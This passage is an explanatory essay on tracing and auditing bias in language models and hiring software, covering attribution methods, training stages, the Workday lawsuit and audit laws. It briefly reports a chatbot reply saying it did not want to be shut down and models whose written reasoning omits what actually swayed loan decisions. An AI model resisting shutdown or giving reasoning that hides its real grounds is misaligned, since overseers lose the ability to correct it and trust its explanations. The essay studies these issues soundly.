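Because a bias towards one letter is harmless, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, repeated the game with words for social groups. To simulate larger groups with less computation, they recorded each model's probabilities for every possible memory and drew the agents' choices from those. With "White" and "African", GPT-4o agents were neutral individually, but between 63% and 100% of the groups settled on "African", with the share rising with group size. Llama 3.1 agents individually preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". With "her" and "his", two models settled on "her" and two on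 "his", although all four had nearly the same individual preferences.

These results do not predict whom a group of agents would hire, because agreeing on the word "African" in a matching game is different from favouring African applicants. They do show that testing one agent can give the wrong size, and even the wrong direction, for a group's lean. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) tested how agents respond to the majority opinion in groups of 20 to 500, using models that included GPT-5 mini. As groups grew, the majority's influence stayed about the same or became slightly stronger, while the agents' own leanings mattered less. A company that wants several agents to discuss job applicants would need to test them together, in groups of the size it plans to use and with the memories they will have built up by the time they discuss applicants.

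## Why is it hard to trace a biased output to its source?

Suppose a chatbot keeps writing "she" about nurses whose sex nobody has mentioned, and careful tests confirm the habit. Asking where the bias came from can mean three different things:

- Which data? Someone who wants to clean up the training text needs to know which documents taught the model the association.
- Which training stage? A developer wants to know whether the bias came from the original text or from later training, such as RLHF.
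- Which people? Someone who wants a change of practice needs to know whose judgements the model copied, or who decided to use them.

Answering one question may not help answer the others. For example, a developer could find that a bias appeared during RLHF and still not know which raters caused it.

### What gets lost on the way

Each step from a person to a model loses information. A rater may have hesitated, or had a good reason, but the record contains only the answer they chose. The developer then merges several raters' answers and often releases only the merged label. A web page may enter the training text without its author's name, or in several copies.

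Training loses the most information about where a bias came from. The program averages its adjustments to the model's internal numbers over a batch of examples. The next batch changes the same numbers again, and so do the later stages of training. Nobody can recover the separate changes from the final numbers, just as nobody can work out the items on a shopping bill from its total.

A developer who kept all the data could replay the training, but even that is not exact. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, repeated a stretch of training from the same starting point, with the same data in the same order, and got different results. They attribute the differences to noise from splitting the work across many chips.

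### A million sentences about nurses

Lost records are part of the problem, but a biased output would be hard to trace even if the records were perfect. For example, the training text might contain a million sentences about nurses, of which 800,000 use "she" and the rest use "he".

| What the developer removes | Share of "she" afterwards | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| One "she" sentence | 79.99998% | 0.00002 |
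| A source of 10,000 sentences, all "she" | 79.8% | 0.2 |
| Eighty such sources | 0% | 80 |

The data cause the pattern, but no single contributor is responsible for it. Removing any one of the eighty sources would not stop the model from picking "she" when it has to choose one pronoun for an unknown nurse. Removing a source with the usual mix of 8,000 "she" and 2,000 "he" would not even change the share of "she" in the data.

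The separate effects don't add up to the total either. Removing one of the eighty sources changes the share by 0.2 points, and eighty such effects sum to about 16 points, but removing all eighty sources changes it by 80. A source's effect depends on what else is in the text, so there is no obviously correct way to divide the total among the sources.

### Estimating the effect of one example

Training-data attribution methods estimate how much particular training examples contributed to an output. The most direct method is to remove an example, retrain the model and see how the output changes. Testing every example this way would require a separate retraining for each, which is impractical for a large model.

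Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a shortcut from statistics. An influence function calculates how the trained model would shift if one example counted very slightly less, then extrapolates to removing it completely. If a model has *n* training examples, the estimate is

change in error on the output ≈ (1/*n*) × g_outputᵀ H⁻¹ g_example

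Here g_example is the example's gradient, which lists how fast the model's error on that example changes as each internal number changes, and so shows which way training on the example pushes those numbers. The gradient g_output is the same list for the output under investigation. H, the Hessian, describes how strongly the training data as a whole constrain the internal numbers, so multiplying by its inverse gives more weight to changes that the data constrain weakly. If the result is positive, removing the example would make the output less likely, which means the example supported that output.

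The nurse sentences can be used to test the formula on a model with only one internal number, its estimate of the share of "she". The penalty for each sentence is half the squared distance between this estimate and the sentence's value (1 for "she", 0 for "he"), and training gives an estimate of 0.8. The gradient for a "she" sentence is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, and H is 1, so removing the sentence should change the estimate by −0.2/1,000,000. This is a fall of 0.00002 percentage points, which is correct. Adding up these changes for all 800,000 "she" sentences gives a fall of 16 points, but removing them all would lower the estimate by 80 points. The formula therefore fails for the large group of sentences that produces the stereotype.

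Koh and Liang checked their estimates on a simple classifier of handwritten digits. They took one digit that the classifier had misread and the 500 training images that they estimated had the most influence on that mistake. When they removed each image in turn and retrained the classifier, the actual changes closely matched the predicted ones.

### Large models break the assumptions

The formula assumes that training has run until no small change to the model would reduce its error. Developers rarely train language models that far. The Hessian also has a row and a column for every internal number in the model. For a model with a billion of these numbers, it would have 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

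*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) did this for models with up to 52 billion internal numbers. One test case was a chatbot's reply that it did not want to be shut down. For a model with 810 million, the most influential passages only shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing". For the largest model, the most influential passage was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer is sorry that its crew must leave. Influence was generally spread over many passages, as in the nurse example.

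Grosse and colleagues acknowledged that earlier work had found influence functions to be a poor match for what happens when a neural network is retrained. They also acknowledged that they could search only part of the training text and that their calculations left out fine-tuning, even though the chatbot in the example had been fine-tuned.

Later tests have been mixed. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that they performed poorly in most settings. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, ran a fairer test than most, because they first established which sentences mattered:

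1. Find all the training sentences with some feature, such as a grammatical pattern or both halves of a fact (Paris and France, say).
2. Train one model with those sentences and another without them.
3. Keep only the test questions that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong.
4. See whether influence functions pick out the sentences that made the difference.

In Sindlinger and colleagues' largest model, up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences had the right feature for patterns like "There are few cars". The best figure was 35% for facts and 30% for reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself". An ordinary keyword search scored 100% on reflexives. Many of the misses were still loosely relevant, since a sentence about Paris that never mentions France may help a model learn France's capital. The models were small, trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens. Sindlinger and colleagues warn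 that wrong attributions could lead to "unwarranted blame".

Checking which training data caused an output takes a lot of computation, even at small scale. The retraining in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, took about 5,700 hours of processor time. *STRIDE* (2026) introduces a faster attribution method and tests several methods against the measured effects of 256 subsets of the training data. A method based on word overlap had a correlation of less than 0.1 with the measured effects at all four model sizes, the largest of which had 1.38 billion parameters. The text that looks most like a biased output is therefore a poor guide to what caused it. STRIDE did better, but Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, still call the task "a fundamental open problem".

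The choice of attribution method also affects the result. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) cites a benchmark on which no method was best at every task. The tasks included filtering out toxic and biased text. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) points out that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. For example, a company accused of using a biased source could try several methods and publish only a result that clears it.

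### Following a stereotype back to documents

The clearest success in tracing social bias to its source involved word embeddings, an older technique that represents each word as a list of numbers. In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018) estimated how much each article in twenty years of the *New York Times* contributed to the association of men with science and women with the arts. They then removed sets of articles and retrained the embeddings. The estimates closely predicted the actual changes in the association (r² of at least 0.985).

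Most articles had almost no effect on the bias score, as the nurse example would suggest, but removing the 0.07% that contributed most reversed it. The score averages over short word lists, and a few articles can shift the rare words in them, such as "astronomy" and "hers", so the reversal probably doesn't mean that a few articles caused the stereotype. Brunet and colleagues regard this sensitivity as a weakness of the score.

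Identifying the influential articles also may not identify anyone responsible for the bias. Those that increased the bias included obituaries of male scientists and a list of new members of an academy of sciences, almost all of whom were men. These articles were presumably accurate, and it would be odd to hold their writers responsible for what a program learned from them. An article about the obstacles facing women in astronomy reduced the bias.

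For modern language models, the best evidence comes from changing a pattern throughout the training text. Nadkarni and colleagues used OLMo 2, whose training data and intermediate versions are public. They gave it sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design" and asked whom the pronoun referred to. The model was more accurate when the pronoun fitted the stereotype of the job. The researchers then repeated a stretch of training from an early point, after swapping the gender of pronouns in documents that mentioned the affected jobs. The gap in accuracy shrank for both stereotypically male and stereotypically female jobs, at both model sizes they tried.

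This is strong evidence that pronouns near job titles help to cause the bias. It doesn't identify any single document as the cause, because the researchers changed all the matching documents together, and it covers only a short stretch of training. Obvious matches are also only part of the cause. In a parallel experiment on facts, the researchers removed every document in the stretch that mentioned both halves of a fact. Accuracy fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above what always guessing the most common answer would score.

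### Comparing the model before and after each stage

Finding the training stage where a bias arose is easier if the developer kept a copy of the model from each stage. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more than 780 such copies, from models with up to 13 billion parameters. They used pairs of sentences such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy", and counted how often a model gave the stereotyped version a higher probability.

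For the smallest OLMo 2 model, the score rose fastest in the first 7% of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict general text. The score then changed little, even during the later training that turns the model into a chatbot. Models' bias towards a stereotype also tended to be stronger when its words appeared together more often in the training text. Yahia and colleagues conclude that developers need to tackle bias during pretraining.

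Gadhia and colleagues seem to contradict that finding only because they measured something different. They found that each later stage of training made OLMo 3 write about women more often, with most of the shift coming at the first of those stages. Women's share of the characters rose overall, but nurses remained mostly women and carpenters mostly men. A developer could therefore blame either the earlier training or the later stages for the nurse who is always "she", depending on whether the complaint is about nurses in particular or the model's characters in general.

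Chance variation can also be mistaken for the effect of a training stage. Yahia and colleagues compared ten models trained with the same settings except for the random seed, which determines such things as a model's starting numbers. Overall stereotype scores differed by at most 4 percentage points, but scores for stereotypes about physical appearance differed by 19. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), three fine-tuning runs that differed only in their seed gave in-group bias scores of 0.04, 0.35 and 0.02. Someone who saw only the second run might have attributed the bias to the fine-tuning data.

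A comparison is more convincing when a similar model goes through the same stage with different data. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) made this comparison for a preference for harmless options rather than a group bias. The preference jumped in one version of OLMo 3.1 when developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse chat replies. It barely appeared in a related model that went through the same stages with pairs ranked by quality of reasoning. This suggests that the chat replies were the source, but it doesn't show which replies or raters were responsible.

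### Asking the model

Asking a model why it made a decision may not reveal the source of a bias. Many models write out their reasoning without being asked, but that reasoning is also generated text, and it can leave out something that affected the answer.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on matched pairs of job, loan and university applications. In one test, the researchers changed a single sentence about religion in 2,500 loan applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When its decision changed between versions, its reasoning cited religion only 12.4% of the time. In one pair, it rejected the first version, citing the applicant's debts, but approved the second on the grounds that creditworthiness outweighed the same debts.

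The researchers collected only one response to each version, so some decisions probably changed by chance, leaving the model no influence of religion to report. The 12.4% may therefore understate how complete the reasoning was. Still, an auditor who read only the reasoning would have had little chance of noticing the gap. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar mismatch in five models, where the correlation between bias in the reasoning and bias in the answer was mostly below 0.6.

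Even a complete account of how a model reached a decision would not reveal where the bias came from, because the model has no record of which documents changed its internal numbers. If someone asks where it learned that nurses are women, it can only produce a plausible answer.

### A bias that researchers did trace

In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and others traced a racial gap in a widely used health algorithm to one decision. The algorithm scored patients so that those with the greatest needs could be enrolled in a programme of extra care. According to *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making*, Black patients were less likely than white patients to be enrolled even when they were sicker.

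The researchers had access to the algorithm's inputs, its scores and what later happened to the patients, so they could test one explanation at a time. One possible explanation was that the algorithm made worse predictions about Black patients, but *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* recounts that it predicted costs equally well for both groups. The problem was that cost was a poor stand-in for need. Black patients had less access to care, so less money was spent on them when they were equally ill, and the algorithm underestimated their needs even though it predicted their costs accurately.

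Once the researchers knew this, they could also work out that a correction would raise Black patients' share of those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%, a result that *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* also reports. They later built a fairer and more accurate version, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, which adds that the study covered one algorithm at one medical centre.

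The algorithm had a single target, which its developers had chosen and could replace. A language model's pretraining target is the next word people wrote, so developers have no equivalent choice they could change to correct the bias about nurses alone. The researchers traced the algorithm's bias to the choice of cost as its target, but not to everyone who had made care harder for Black patients to get. The lower spending on those patients came from many separate decisions by different people, as did the 800,000 sentences that use "she".

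## Who can audit these systems, and who is responsible for their bias?

Few auditors have as much access as the researchers who traced the health algorithm's bias. When an employer buys software to screen job applicants, several parties hold the evidence:

| Party | What it usually has | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The training data, the model's internal numbers and records of its training | Knowledge of how employers use the scores |
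| Software vendor | The finished product, its settings and often the stored applications | The right to use its customers' data as it likes |
| Employer | The applications, the scores and the final decisions | The training data and the model's internal numbers |
| Applicant | Their own application and the reply | Almost everything else, including whether a model scored them |

The developer and the vendor are sometimes the same company.

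### What each kind of access can show

Someone who can only submit inputs and read outputs can still run matched-pair tests. Researchers have used this method to audit chatbots as screeners of job applicants. Commercial hiring software is harder to test this way because outsiders usually can't submit hundreds of invented applications and see the scores. Even if a vendor provides a test account, the employer may use different settings or a different cutoff.

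Logs of real decisions show how groups fare under the settings an employer actually uses. Auditors can also use them to separate the model's effect from the recruiters'. Suppose a model recommends 50% of men and 50% of women, and recruiters interview only recommended applicants, choosing 80% of the men and 60% of the women. Overall, 40% of men and 30% of women get interviews, a ratio of 0.75, which is below the four-fifths mark. A test of the model alone would miss this disparity. But the logs don't show how well rejected applicants would have done the job, so an auditor can't tell how many rejections were mistakes.

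Access to the training data and the model's internal numbers helps an auditor explain a gap. For example, the auditor can find out whether the model learned from past hiring decisions and can retrain it on different data. Tracing a particular output to its source is still slow and often inconclusive. Even with complete access to the model, an auditor would miss the recruiters' preference for men, which appears only in the employer's logs.

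### Estimating a group that nobody recorded

An auditor who has the logs still needs to know which group each applicant belongs to. US employers often ask applicants about race and sex, but answering is voluntary. To prevent discrimination, federal law generally forbids employers to ask about disability before making a job offer. Disabled people are also hard to analyse as a single group, because a personality test that screens out people with depression may have no effect on people who use wheelchairs.

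Auditors can estimate what is missing, for instance by inferring race from names and addresses or age from graduation years. Errors in these estimates tend to hide bias. Suppose a tool selects 50% of white applicants and 35% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.7. If a fifth of the people in each estimated group really belong to the other, and the errors have nothing to do with who gets selected, the measured rates are

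0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 35% = 47% and 0.8 × 35% + 0.2 × 50% = 38%

The ratio is now 0.81, so the tool appears to satisfy the four-fifths rule.

### Can a vendor count as an employer?

The best-known US case alleging bias in hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He alleges that he has applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform since 2017 and that every employer rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. No court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminate, and the company denies that they do.

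US federal employment discrimination law mainly covers employers, but it defines "employer" to include an employer's agents. Workday argued that it only sells software. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) let a discrimination case against the company proceed on the theory that it acted as an agent of employers. Judge Rita Lin reasoned that a company becomes an agent if employers hand it a traditional part of their role, such as rejecting applicants, whether a person or a program does the work.

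Lin contrasted this with an employer who uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker would not be liable, because the employer alone chose the rule. She also asked Workday's lawyer about a vendor that secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. The lawyer accepted that employers who didn't know about the screening could not be liable for intentional discrimination. Nobody would then be liable for it unless the vendor counted as an agent.

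Lin dismissed other parts of the case. She held that Workday is not an employment agency, because it screens applicants but does not find them. She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, because knowing that a tool harms a group is not the same as intending the harm. To prove the main remaining claims, which were of disparate impact, Mobley has to identify a practice and show that it significantly disadvantaged a protected group.

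At this early stage, he only had to make that plausible. Lin relied on the number and timing of his rejections and on his allegations about biased training data. The rejections alone are weak evidence of the cause. According to Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), the plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. If each application independently had that chance of an offer, a run of 100 rejections would happen about once in 2,700 tries. With a 3% chance, it would happen about once in 20. A long run of rejections would be more likely if the same weakness in a résumé put off many employers, as it could.

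In June 2026 Lin extended Workday's possible liability under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Workday wanted to be liable only if its customers were. Lin rejected this, holding that an agent is directly liable for its own part in hiring. She also allowed people outside California to use the state's law, because they allege that Workday designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there.

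The same ruling let one plaintiff argue that the tools penalised signs of illness. HR Dive reports that she is a cancer survivor with asthma, and that her claim concerns medical leave and patterns of treatment and recovery. Lin dismissed a claim of bias against Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it, and did not rule on whether such a bias exists.

The age claim has a legal weakness that no audit could fix. Workday cites two federal appeals courts in other regions to argue that the age discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact. Judge Lin disagrees. In July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal the question immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

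### Who has to hand over the evidence?

Workday told HR Dive that it "rigorously" tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. The plaintiffs asked for those tests. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes how Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused the request in May 2026. Attorney-client privilege protected the material because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and the tests were meant to help them give legal advice. Workday did not waive that privilege by saying publicly that it tests for bias. PYMNTS, summarising an article by lawyers at Norton Rose Fulbright, adds that Workday did have to produce historical data underlying its bias audits.

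A company can therefore advertise that it tests for bias and keep the results secret. For this reason, Maatman and colleagues advise companies to put lawyers in charge of testing. The best defence of the rule is that companies might not look for bias if any result could be used against them. But outsiders can't treat a test as evidence of fairness if they can't see how the company did it or what it found.

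Beeler also denied the plaintiffs' request for the data of people who had applied for jobs with Workday's customers. CDF Labor Law (2026) notes that the customer owns this data under Workday's contract. The contract lets Workday disclose the data under a court order, but Beeler held that this did not give Workday legal control of it. When the plaintiffs subpoenaed some of the customers, they were told to ask Workday. Beeler encouraged the parties to find a solution together.

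She did order Workday to produce reports on the makeup of its own workforce, because it hires with the same tools. These reports could bear on whether Workday knew of possible disparities, but they can't show how its tools treated applicants at thousands of other companies.

### Can thousands of applicants sue together?

One applicant can rarely prove a statistical disparity alone, so it matters whether many can sue together. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) provisionally allowed this for the age discrimination claim. The collective covers people aged 40 or over who applied for jobs through Workday from 24 September 2020. They qualify only if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application without recommending them, and either passed that result to the employer or rejected them automatically.

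Workday objected that it doesn't recommend anyone, that employers can switch the AI features off, and that applicants have very different qualifications. Lin replied that a "low" score from its Candidate Skills Match feature could count as the denial of a recommendation. She thought the applicants all shared the question of whether the system disadvantages older applicants. But the standard at this stage was low, and she let Workday challenge the grouping once there was more evidence.

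Workday estimated that employers had used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications in the period. Some accounts use this figure to illustrate the size of the case, including *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026). The figure includes applications that no AI feature scored, so it is not a count of rejections by AI.

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the case as a class action. They allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing staff and may therefore reproduce the biases that shaped those workforces. On 10 November Workday opposed the request and also asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday argues that:

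- The case concerns three features: Candidate Skills Match, which compares a résumé with a job posting; Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits a vacancy; and Fetch, which finds past applicants for recruiters. Two different companies built them and trained them on different data, and each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them.
- Recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to examine job by job whether Workday acted as an agent.
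- For most of the 15,000 people, there is no evidence that its AI scored them at all.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained does not include it, and gave no opinion on causation.
- The plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and at nearly 500 that had not.

The first argument is serious. Workday acquired Spotlight and Fetch when it bought HiredScore in 2024, and People Matters reports that Workday had earlier described HiredScore as a separate product on separate technology. Tools trained on different data need not share a bias, and even one tool can pass the four-fifths rule at one cutoff and fail it at another. But the tools could still share a bias if both sets of training data reflect employers' preference for younger staff. Measuring each feature separately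 would settle this better than knowing who built it. Grouping plaintiffs by feature would address part of Workday's objection, though not the part about customers' settings.

The comparison between employers is less informative than it looks, because most job applications end in rejection or silence, and people who have had that experience are the most likely to join a lawsuit about it. Their declarations can't show whether the AI made a difference. To find out, someone would need to compare how older and younger applicants fared with and without each feature. The plaintiffs don't have the age data for this, but they still have the burden of proof. On 9 March 2027, Lin is due to hear both of Workday's arguments for splitting up the plaintiffs.

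### New York City's compulsory audits

New York City tried to make employers produce evidence about bias before anyone sues. Its Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring or promotion. Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

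The auditor calculates selection-rate ratios by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although someone suing under another law may be able to use that ratio as evidence.

For the 2024 study *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The missing reports don't prove that employers broke the law. An employer can decide that its tool falls outside the law's definition, for example because recruiters give other information more weight than the tool's output, and outsiders can't check that decision.

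The city can impose penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but only for violations it finds. In December 2025, New York State's comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

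Full compliance would still leave large gaps. The audits do not cover age or disability, so they would not have tested two of Mobley's claims. They leave out applicants whose race or sex is unknown, apart from stating how many there were. An employer may also be able to rely on an audit that pools data from several employers. Suppose a tool produces these results:

| | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Ratio |
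|---|---|---|---|
| Employer 1 | 500 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 | 0.60 |
| Employer 2 | 1,500 of 3,000 | 1,650 of 3,000 | 1.10 (Black to white) |
| Both together | 2,000 of 4,000 | 1,950 of 4,000 | 0.98 |

A Black applicant to the first employer would see a ratio of 0.98 in the audit, but not the much lower rate at that employer. A ratio near 1 also doesn't show that the tool picks the right people within each group.

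### Which rules apply, and when?

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes most AI used in recruitment as high-risk. Providers, the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name, must examine their training data for biases likely to lead to discrimination and take steps to reduce them. They must also document the system and design it to keep logs. Employers who use the system must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it and monitor how it works. To address missing data, the Act lets providers use sensitive information such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions.

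These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for recruitment systems until as late as December 2027, so employers and vendors can no longer rely on the original date. The EU's existing discrimination and data protection laws apply in the meantime.

California rules in force since 1 October 2025 confirm that the state's employment discrimination law covers automated systems, and require employers to keep the related records for four years. A court may consider whether a company tested for bias, and how well. A company that wants credit for its tests would presumably have to disclose them, which gives it a reason not to claim legal privilege over everything. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that a bill to stop employers from relying on AI alone to discipline or dismiss workers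 was awaiting the governor's signature at the end of September 2026.

Colorado's 2024 AI law, since repealed, required developers and the companies using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Its replacement is not yet in force. Mills reports that since 1 October 2026 employers in Connecticut can't use an AI system's involvement as a defence against a discrimination claim.

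The federal government has moved in the opposite direction. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to make enforcing disparate-impact liability a low priority. In a June 2026 memo, the government argued that such enforcement contradicts Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination, as Mills also reports. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, had earlier supported Mobley's case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and a president can't repeal a statute by executive order, so individuals can still sue. But they must do so without help from federal investigators, who can demand records that an applicant would struggle to get.

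### Developer, employer or both?

These rules assign responsibility to those who can change the system or decide whether to use it. None of the rules makes raters or past recruiters responsible for what a model learned from them. That seems right, because removing any one person's judgements would usually change the model very little, and most of those people had no say in how others would use their judgements.

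Developers and vendors can best correct a bias that affects every customer, because they can inspect the training data and fix the product once for everyone. If only employers were liable, thousands of them would have to test the same product separately, many with too few applicants to detect the bias. But a vendor can't easily stop an employer from choosing a harmful cutoff or ignoring women's scores.

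Employers control those choices and have the logs. Making them liable also gives them a reason to demand evidence before they buy. A lawyer quoted by Sellers advises employers to check vendors even if a product is advertised as free of bias, because employers can be liable for a vendor's mistakes. Employment Law Worldview's *When Artificial Intelligence Discriminates* notes that some lawsuits have targeted the employers that used the tools. Relying on employers alone has a weakness, because a small company has little power to make a vendor reveal how its model works.

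Shared responsibility better fits how bias arises, provided that each party answers for what it controls. In the example where recruiters interviewed fewer of the recommended women, only the employer would be responsible. If the model recommended 50% of men and 35% of women, the vendor should be responsible, and so should an employer that saw the gap in its logs and kept using the model. The California ruling against Workday similarly treats a vendor's liability as separate from the employer's. However, each party may blame the other while neither produces the data, as happened with the requests for applicants' records. Contracts could prevent some of this by requiring vendors to support independent tests and employers to keep the logs needed for those tests.

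General chatbots fit this division less well. A manager who pastes résumés into one may have no hiring vendor, and the developer may not know the model is being used for hiring. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that turns a general system into a high-risk one by changing its intended purpose can take on the provider's duties, even though it has no access to the training data. In the US, it is unclear whether Lin's reasoning would make the chatbot's developer an agent. The chatbot is involved in the decision in a way that a spreadsheet is not, but its developer never agreed to screen applicants.

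## Does keeping disagreement in the data help?

If the bias comes from combining many people's labels into one, the most direct remedy is to change who gives the labels or how the developer combines them. A developer can recruit different raters, release every rater's labels, or train on the spread of labels for each item. The most ambitious option is a perspectivist model, which predicts how different raters or groups would judge an item rather than a single majority label.

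### Recruiting different raters

Recruiting from a targeted group helps only if enough of its members join. In the earlier example of a phrase that 90% of the targeted group and 20% of everyone else found offensive, five-person panels labelled it "offensive" about 22% of the time. If the group made up half the rater pool instead of a fifth, the figure would be 59%. But comments can insult many different groups, and a single pool can't draw half its raters from each of them.

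Raters' countries matter too, and few datasets record them. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, searched 1,062 candidate papers and found eight safety datasets that recorded both the raters' demographics and where they came from. They then used an international survey of values to sort countries into four quadrants, by whether people lean traditional or secular and whether they put more weight on survival or self-expression.

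In the four largest datasets that allowed this comparison, between 11% and 14% of items would probably seem unsafe to most people in exactly one cultural quadrant. For example, all five raters from traditional, self-expressive countries found a comment attacking the Catholic Church harmful, but none of the eight from secular, self-expressive countries did. Many of these cases are uncertain because some quadrants had as few as three raters for an item. Under a stricter threshold, the share fell to about 3%.

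Recruiting in more countries would not protect these minority views if the developer then took a majority vote, because the other three quadrants would usually win.

### Keeping every label

Releasing individual labels takes little extra work, since the developer has already collected them, and it lets other people combine them differently later, but it is still uncommon. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) reviewed more than 110 papers on disagreement between raters and found that a shortage of datasets with individual labels has held the research back. Few of the existing datasets include information about the raters.

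Training on the spread of labels needs no information about raters. If two of five raters call a comment abusive, the developer sets the target at 0.4 and penalises the model's probability *q* by

−[0.4 log *q* + 0.6 log(1 − *q*)]

which is lowest when *q* is 0.4. The model learns which comments divide people, and a developer can send those to a human moderator. But, as with any averaged label, it can't tell who objects.

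Perspectivist models keep track of who gave each label. One common design has a shared part that processes the text and a separate output for each rater. This works badly when a dataset has thousands of raters with only a few labels each. Another design represents each rater as a list of numbers, much as word embeddings represent words. Xu and Jurgens conclude that the most successful models share information between raters, so that what the model learns about one rater helps it predict other raters' labels.

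### Predicting the view of the people a comment targets

*When the Majority is Wrong* describes a perspectivist model for offensive comments. Its training data had five ratings per comment, from 0 (not at all offensive) to 4 (very offensive). It works like this:

1. Describe each rater in words, such as "a 55-64 year old white female", and add their answers to a short survey about what they read online and what they think of it.
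2. Train a language model to read this description together with a comment and predict the rating that the person gave.
3. Train a second language model to name the group or groups that a comment could harm.
4. For a new comment, find the raters who belong to the named group, predict each one's rating and take the average.

If the group's predicted average differs from the majority's, a developer can treat the label as doubtful or ask a person to decide. The predictions also show how much members of the group are likely to disagree with one another, which a single group score would not show.

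This model's average error in predicting individual ratings was 0.69 points, 22% lower than the 0.88 points of a model that read only the comment. Its error for the targeted group's average rating was also 22% lower, at 0.59 points compared with 0.76. Its error in predicting how much raters would differ was a third lower.

Naming the group is the weak step, and if the model gets it wrong, the system consults the wrong people. When the researchers checked 100 comments by hand, the model named exactly the right groups for 58% of them and at least partly the right ones for 81%. The method also has trouble with comments claiming that one group harms another, because both groups may have a stake in the decision.

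### Letting the user choose a jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the user choose the group of raters. Someone setting up a comment filter might ask for a jury of six men and six women, split evenly between four racial groups. The system draws raters who fit that description from its dataset, predicts how each would judge the comment, and averages their predicted ratings. It repeats the draw many times and takes the median result, so that one unusual jury doesn't determine the outcome.

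Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. The share of non-white jurors was 2.9 times as high as in the original dataset, and the share of non-binary jurors was 31.5 times as high. These juries changed the classification of 14% of comments. That figure measures how much the choice of jury matters, but not whether the new classifications were better. The system also predicted individual jurors' ratings with an average error of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier.

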